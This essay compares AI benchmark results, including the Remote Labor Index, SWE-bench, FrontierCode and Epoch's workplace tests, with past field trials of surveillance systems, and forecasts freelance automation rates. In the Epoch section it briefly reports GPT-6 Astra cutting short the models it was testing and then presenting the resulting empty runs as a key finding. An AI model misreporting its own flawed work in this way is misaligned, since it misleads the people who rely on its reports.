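| Who does the work | Automation rate | AI cost per project | Total for 100 projects |
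|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals only | – | – | $20,000 |
| AI first, October 2025 | 2.5% | $2.34 | $20,700 |
| AI first, November 2026, cheaper run | 41.3% | $50 | $17,700 |
| AI first, November 2026, dearer run | 41.3% | $150 | $27,700 |

Mazeika and colleagues spent an average of $2.34. The Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 figures, $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, are spending limits, so actual costs may be lower.

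In 2025, checking the results alone cost more than the AI saved, because people had to look at 100 results to find two or three good ones. Most alarms for rare events are false for the same reason. When 41.3% of the results are good, trying the AI first saves money if its work and the checking together cost less than about $83 a project.

The calculation treats all projects as equally valuable, which they aren't. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of their total value ($1,720 of $143,991), because the ones it completed were cheaper than average. A client with large projects would need to know what percentage of the total value Fable 5.2 earned, but Anthropic's table gives only the percentage of projects it completed.

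It also assumes that the checker catches every failure. The evaluators could compare the work with a professional's version, but an ordinary client can't. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it. The automation rate doesn't measure how often that would happen, just as most field trials of surveillance don't measure misses.

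### How much the setup contributed

Testing a camera system elsewhere means using new cameras, while testing a general model elsewhere also means using a new harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it. Fortune (2026) reported an extreme case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. A company that buys the model without the more powerful harness may get results closer to the lower score.

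The index's setup changed a lot between launch and mid-2026. At launch, some agents had an hour per project by default, and none spent more than $30. By mid-2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the money ran out.

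These changes make the test more like real use, and the Center for AI Safety says they improve results. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better equipment, much as the Caltech pedestrian scores reflected both better detectors and corrected labels. To separate the two, someone would have to run the 2025 models in the 2026 setup.

Later models can be compared more directly. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.1 scores 17.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as any of them, and equipment alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

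The index has no second collection of projects from other freelancers and clients. Without one, nobody can tell whether the 41.3% figure would hold for an agency in another country or for an architect with stricter clients.

### One attempt, judged by people

The automation rate is a much better metric than a count of correct answers because it measures how often a client would accept the work. It doesn't show how badly the rejected projects failed. At launch, 17.6% of AI deliverables had corrupted or empty files, which a client would notice in seconds, while 45.6% were of poor quality, which can take longer to notice and may be fixable.

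Two models could also have the same 41% success rate for different reasons. One might always succeed on the same 41% of projects and fail on the rest, while the other might have a 41% chance of succeeding on every project. A client could learn which projects to give the first model, but would have to check all of the second model's work. Running each project several times would show which of the two a model more closely resembles.

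A model's score can drop considerably when repeated tries must all be correct. Kelly and colleagues (2026), at Google, built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86%, so the failure rate rose from about 3% to 14%. The stricter score matters more to an operator who needs the same job done correctly every day.

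Having people judge the projects is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead. It set the judge's threshold using projects from earlier models, 3.3% of which people had passed, and then applied it to projects from two newer models.

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models almost as people did, but it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. This is another example of domain shift, since the judge's threshold suited the mistakes of older models but not the more polished mistakes of newer ones. Scores from an automated judge are therefore useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how much work they can do.

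Human judges make mistakes too. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' audits are better evidence. The researchers rechecked every pass and 50 randomly chosen comparisons, and found no good work wrongly rejected in those 50. With a sample that small, the true share of wrong rejections could have been as high as 5.8%, more than twice the share of projects that the best agent passed.

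### Complete briefs and missing kinds of work

Several of the index's conditions make the work easier than an ordinary job. The freelancer who did the project supplied the brief and the input files, and the researchers made sure these were sufficient, whereas real clients forget things and change their minds. The index also leaves out jobs that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results, as with search engine optimisation. It covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large freelance platform.

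Other conditions make the test harder. The researchers told the agents not to ask questions, and a failed project got no second round of comments from the client, though freelancers often get one. They also excluded content writing because AI could already do many such projects, so AI's average success rate across all remote work could be higher than the index suggests. Nobody has measured these effects, so it isn't clear whether the index overstates or understates readiness on balance.

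In the index, success doesn't fall as the professional's hours rise. This differs from coding, where models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so researchers summarise a model by the length of task it can handle. The index results can't be extended in that way. Current models can produce some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, so an agency can't assume that short jobs are safe to delegate.

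The index does well on secrecy because the researchers keep 230 of the projects private and nobody can find the briefs by searching the web. But like NIST's later tests, the index reuses the same material for every new model, so companies could gradually fit their models to it.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

The index does not yet have a field trial in which real clients submit new projects and decide what to pay for. Programming offers the best substitute, because the same kind of work is both scored automatically and judged by people.

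SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests decide whether it passes. In a real project, a maintainer also has to agree to merge the change. The nonprofit METR compared the two judgments in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

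Maintainers are strict and don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68%. METR divided the AI's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and maintainers would have turned down about half the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

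Like the Paris alarms for maintenance workers on the tracks, much of this code was technically correct but not useful as it stood. The models were at a bit of a disadvantage, though, because they had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and the newest model it tested was from 2025. The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that tests written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions, but in a small check of changes that had failed the tests, METR found this for only one problem in 27.

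Benchmark makers have responded by scoring code against maintainers' standards. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues argued that models had already been shown to write correct code, and that the question now was whether they could write good code. In the second full version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote criteria for their own projects, each spending over 40 hours per task. A change that fails an essential criterion scores zero. If a prompt mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, a good solution has to fix it in both places.

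| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Every model scored lower on the harder tasks, but some dropped much more than others. SWE-2 was less than five points behind the leader on the old version and more than 21 behind on the new one. Similarly, the re-ID methods nearly tied on Market-1501 but scored further apart in Graz. A buyer who chooses the cheaper product because its score is close on an easier benchmark may therefore find that it does much worse on harder tasks.

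### Trials with people doing real work

A change that a maintainer accepts may not have saved anyone time. In METR's randomised trial of 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. METR was surprised, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. It thinks the findings of its later review by maintainers partly explain the result, since developers have to find and repair whatever the tests don't catch. The trial used the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much time developers save with the models of late 2026.

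A biology trial gave a similar result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who worked in a laboratory, some with help from AI models and some without. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. A trial of that size can miss a modest benefit. Still, carrying out a laboratory procedure takes more than knowing the right answers to written questions about it.

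Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning experiments and designing charts. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October 2026 the leading models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. They call this "still a failed task", because someone has to find and fix the other 35%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

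In the next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so an employer choosing by the index would have seen no reason to prefer either. On Epoch's own work, however, Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%.

Epoch's researchers set these tasks up as tests and graded the results by hand, so they are not ordinary field trials, but they do use a real employer's standard. The tests also showed that Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

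### Do software flaws outrun repairs as alarms outran patrols?

For the seventh step, the Remote Labor Index is most like searching recordings after an incident. An agent that succeeds 41% of the time can help, as the Dutch shopping-mall system did, if its failures are easy to spot.

Surveillance alarm software seems to be an even closer match to current AI. It produced more alarms than patrols could usefully answer, just as AI now finds security flaws in software faster than people repair them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the combined total had a recorded fix.

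Attackers also never exploit most security flaws. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and attackers exploit about 1.4% of them. That is one in 71, compared with one alarm in 150 worth passing on in the Paris metro. In both cases, a better detector produces more findings to review, and too few people can decide which ones deserve attention.

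The two cases differ after that. A bag left on a platform is gone by evening, whether or not anyone checked it, but a software flaw stays open until someone fixes it, and attackers have AI tools too. Ignoring a backlog of flaws is therefore more dangerous than ignoring a night's alarms. But a single repair can protect every copy of a program, while a patrol deals with one intruder at a time. AI can also help write the repair. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

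The 4% also describes a single point in time. Maintainers need time to repair a flaw, and some fixes may be missing from the list. So the parallel with surveillance is a sound warning that finding problems doesn't solve them, but a poor basis for predicting that the backlog will last as long as it did there. The share of flaws that maintainers repair within 90 days of a report would be much more useful.

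### Where the comparison with surveillance fails

General models need less fitting to each site than surveillance systems do. Developers in Mannheim had to stage and film fights to get training data, but a company that wants an AI agent to draw floor plans can write instructions and attach examples the same afternoon. Broad training already helped pedestrian detectors on unfamiliar footage, and language models generalize much further. They still have to learn an employer's unwritten preferences, as Epoch's designers found when Fable 5.1 was given many examples of their charts and still produced a cluttered one.

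Scores on current AI evaluations also rise much faster than scores on vision benchmarks did. Detectors took 14 years to go from missing more than half of the pedestrians in the Caltech benchmark to missing fewer than people do. A single upgrade, from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, more than doubled the score on the Remote Labor Index. If a field trial lasted a year, like the one at Willesden Green, users would already have replaced the model by the time the results came out.

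The biggest exception is work that a computer can check completely. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A day later, sooner than any referee could have read it, the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof, as they explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

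A proof checker tests for exactly what a mathematician wants from a proof, so there is no further gap between the score and performance in the field. Rebuilding a video game's source code from the finished program comes close to this, because an agent can keep comparing its version with the original until they match. Such projects used to take hobbyists years.

Automatic checking may also help during training. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* guesses that tasks where a model can measure its progress and keep improving are well represented in training data and inherently easier for models.

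But a computer check closes the gap only if it covers everything the user wants. SWE-bench Verified also uses automatic tests, yet maintainers rejected about half of the solutions that passed. Tests can confirm that a program gives the right output in certain cases, but not that the next developer will understand the code. So before trusting a high score on an automatically graded task, a buyer should ask what a user might still dislike about an answer that passes. There is very little to dislike in a formal proof of the right statement, but a floor plan can pass its checks and still have many faults.

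### Slow diffusion or rapid change

People who agree on all these results still disagree about how fast AI will change ordinary work. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the change will be slow. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. In their view, after models improve, companies still have to turn them into products, and people and institutions have to change their habits, which happens most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

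Higher benchmark scores would not have solved several of the problems that surveillance projects faced. New York's project had damaged cables and faced a lawsuit, France's experiment depended on a parliamentary timetable, and staff at Willesden Green left many alerts unanswered.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved towards the opposite view in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Someone who holds this view could reply that surveillance is a misleading precedent. Surveillance software was narrow, improved slowly and couldn't help with its own installation, whereas an AI that does research could improve itself and take over much of the integration work.

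Early evidence doesn't show AI doing that research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't yet. This is compatible with Patel's forecast, which is about the next couple of years.

The disagreement is about what causes the remaining delay. Better models will shorten it if it is mostly work that a model can do, such as labelling data, connecting software and writing documentation, and the lags seen in surveillance will then far overestimate it. Better models will help less if the delay comes mostly from laws, cables, liability and trust. Surveillance had plenty of both kinds of delay. Freelance design work has few legal barriers and needs no cables, so its delay should be shorter than that of police cameras. The delay in mathematics is shorter still, but this is weak evidence about jobs whose results a computer can't check, which are most of the jobs in the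 index.

### A forecast for freelance projects

A design agency might want to know what share of ordinary projects, of the kinds in the index, an AI agent will complete to a client's satisfaction by December 2027 without human corrections.

A success rate can't rise past 100%, so it is better to project the odds of success. At 2.5%, the best agent had one success for every 39 failures. At 41.3%, it had about 0.7 successes for every failure, so the odds had risen 27-fold in 13 months. The table extends this growth in the odds for another 13 months, at the same pace and at slower ones.

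| Pace of improvement | Odds multiply by | Automation rate in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 27 | 95% |
| Half as fast | 5.2 | 79% |
| A quarter as fast | 2.3 | 62% |

Progress will probably slow, because some of the past pace came from longer running times and better tools, and the remaining projects may be harder. A range of 60% to 90% seems reasonable, with 75% as the best guess.

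Real clients will accept less than that. In METR's review, people accepted about half of what had passed an automatic test. The loss should be smaller for the index because it already relies on human judges, but its briefs are unusually complete, which could make the loss larger. If clients accept between half and nine-tenths of what the index would pass, the field figure is 21% to 37% today and roughly 30% to 80% in December 2027. The last range is wide mostly because there has been no field trial.

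Anyone can already buy access to these agents, so the first purchase has happened. Routine use, with a person checking each result, is likely by the end of 2027 for jobs that take minutes to check. Published evidence of adequate performance will probably come later. For wrong-way alarms and face recognition, that evidence came about six to eight years after the first test that resembled the job. The same interval counted from October 2025 gives 2031 to 2033. If agents need less adjustment for each site, it could take as little as two years, so the full range is late 2027 to 2033, and 2029 is a fair middle estimate.

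Several observations would change these numbers:

- **The index in mid-2027.** A rate above 75% would mean that progress had barely slowed, and the forecast should move towards 90%. A rate below 50% would put it under the bottom of the range.
- **Repeated runs of the same projects.** If the same ones pass every time, agencies can learn what to delegate, and routine use should come sooner. If the successes move around, every result needs checking.
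- **A randomised trial with paying clients.** An agency could assign incoming projects by lot to an AI agent or a professional, then count how many each client sends back and how many faults turn up after payment. Even 200 projects would replace the guess of half to nine-tenths with a measurement.
- **Epoch's own work.** If a model meets the full employee standard on open-ended tasks such as planning an experiment, that would support Patel's timetable more than another proof would.
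- **The backlog of software flaws.** If maintainers start repairing reported flaws as fast as AI finds them, human capacity is less of a limit than it was for alarms, and the later dates become less likely.
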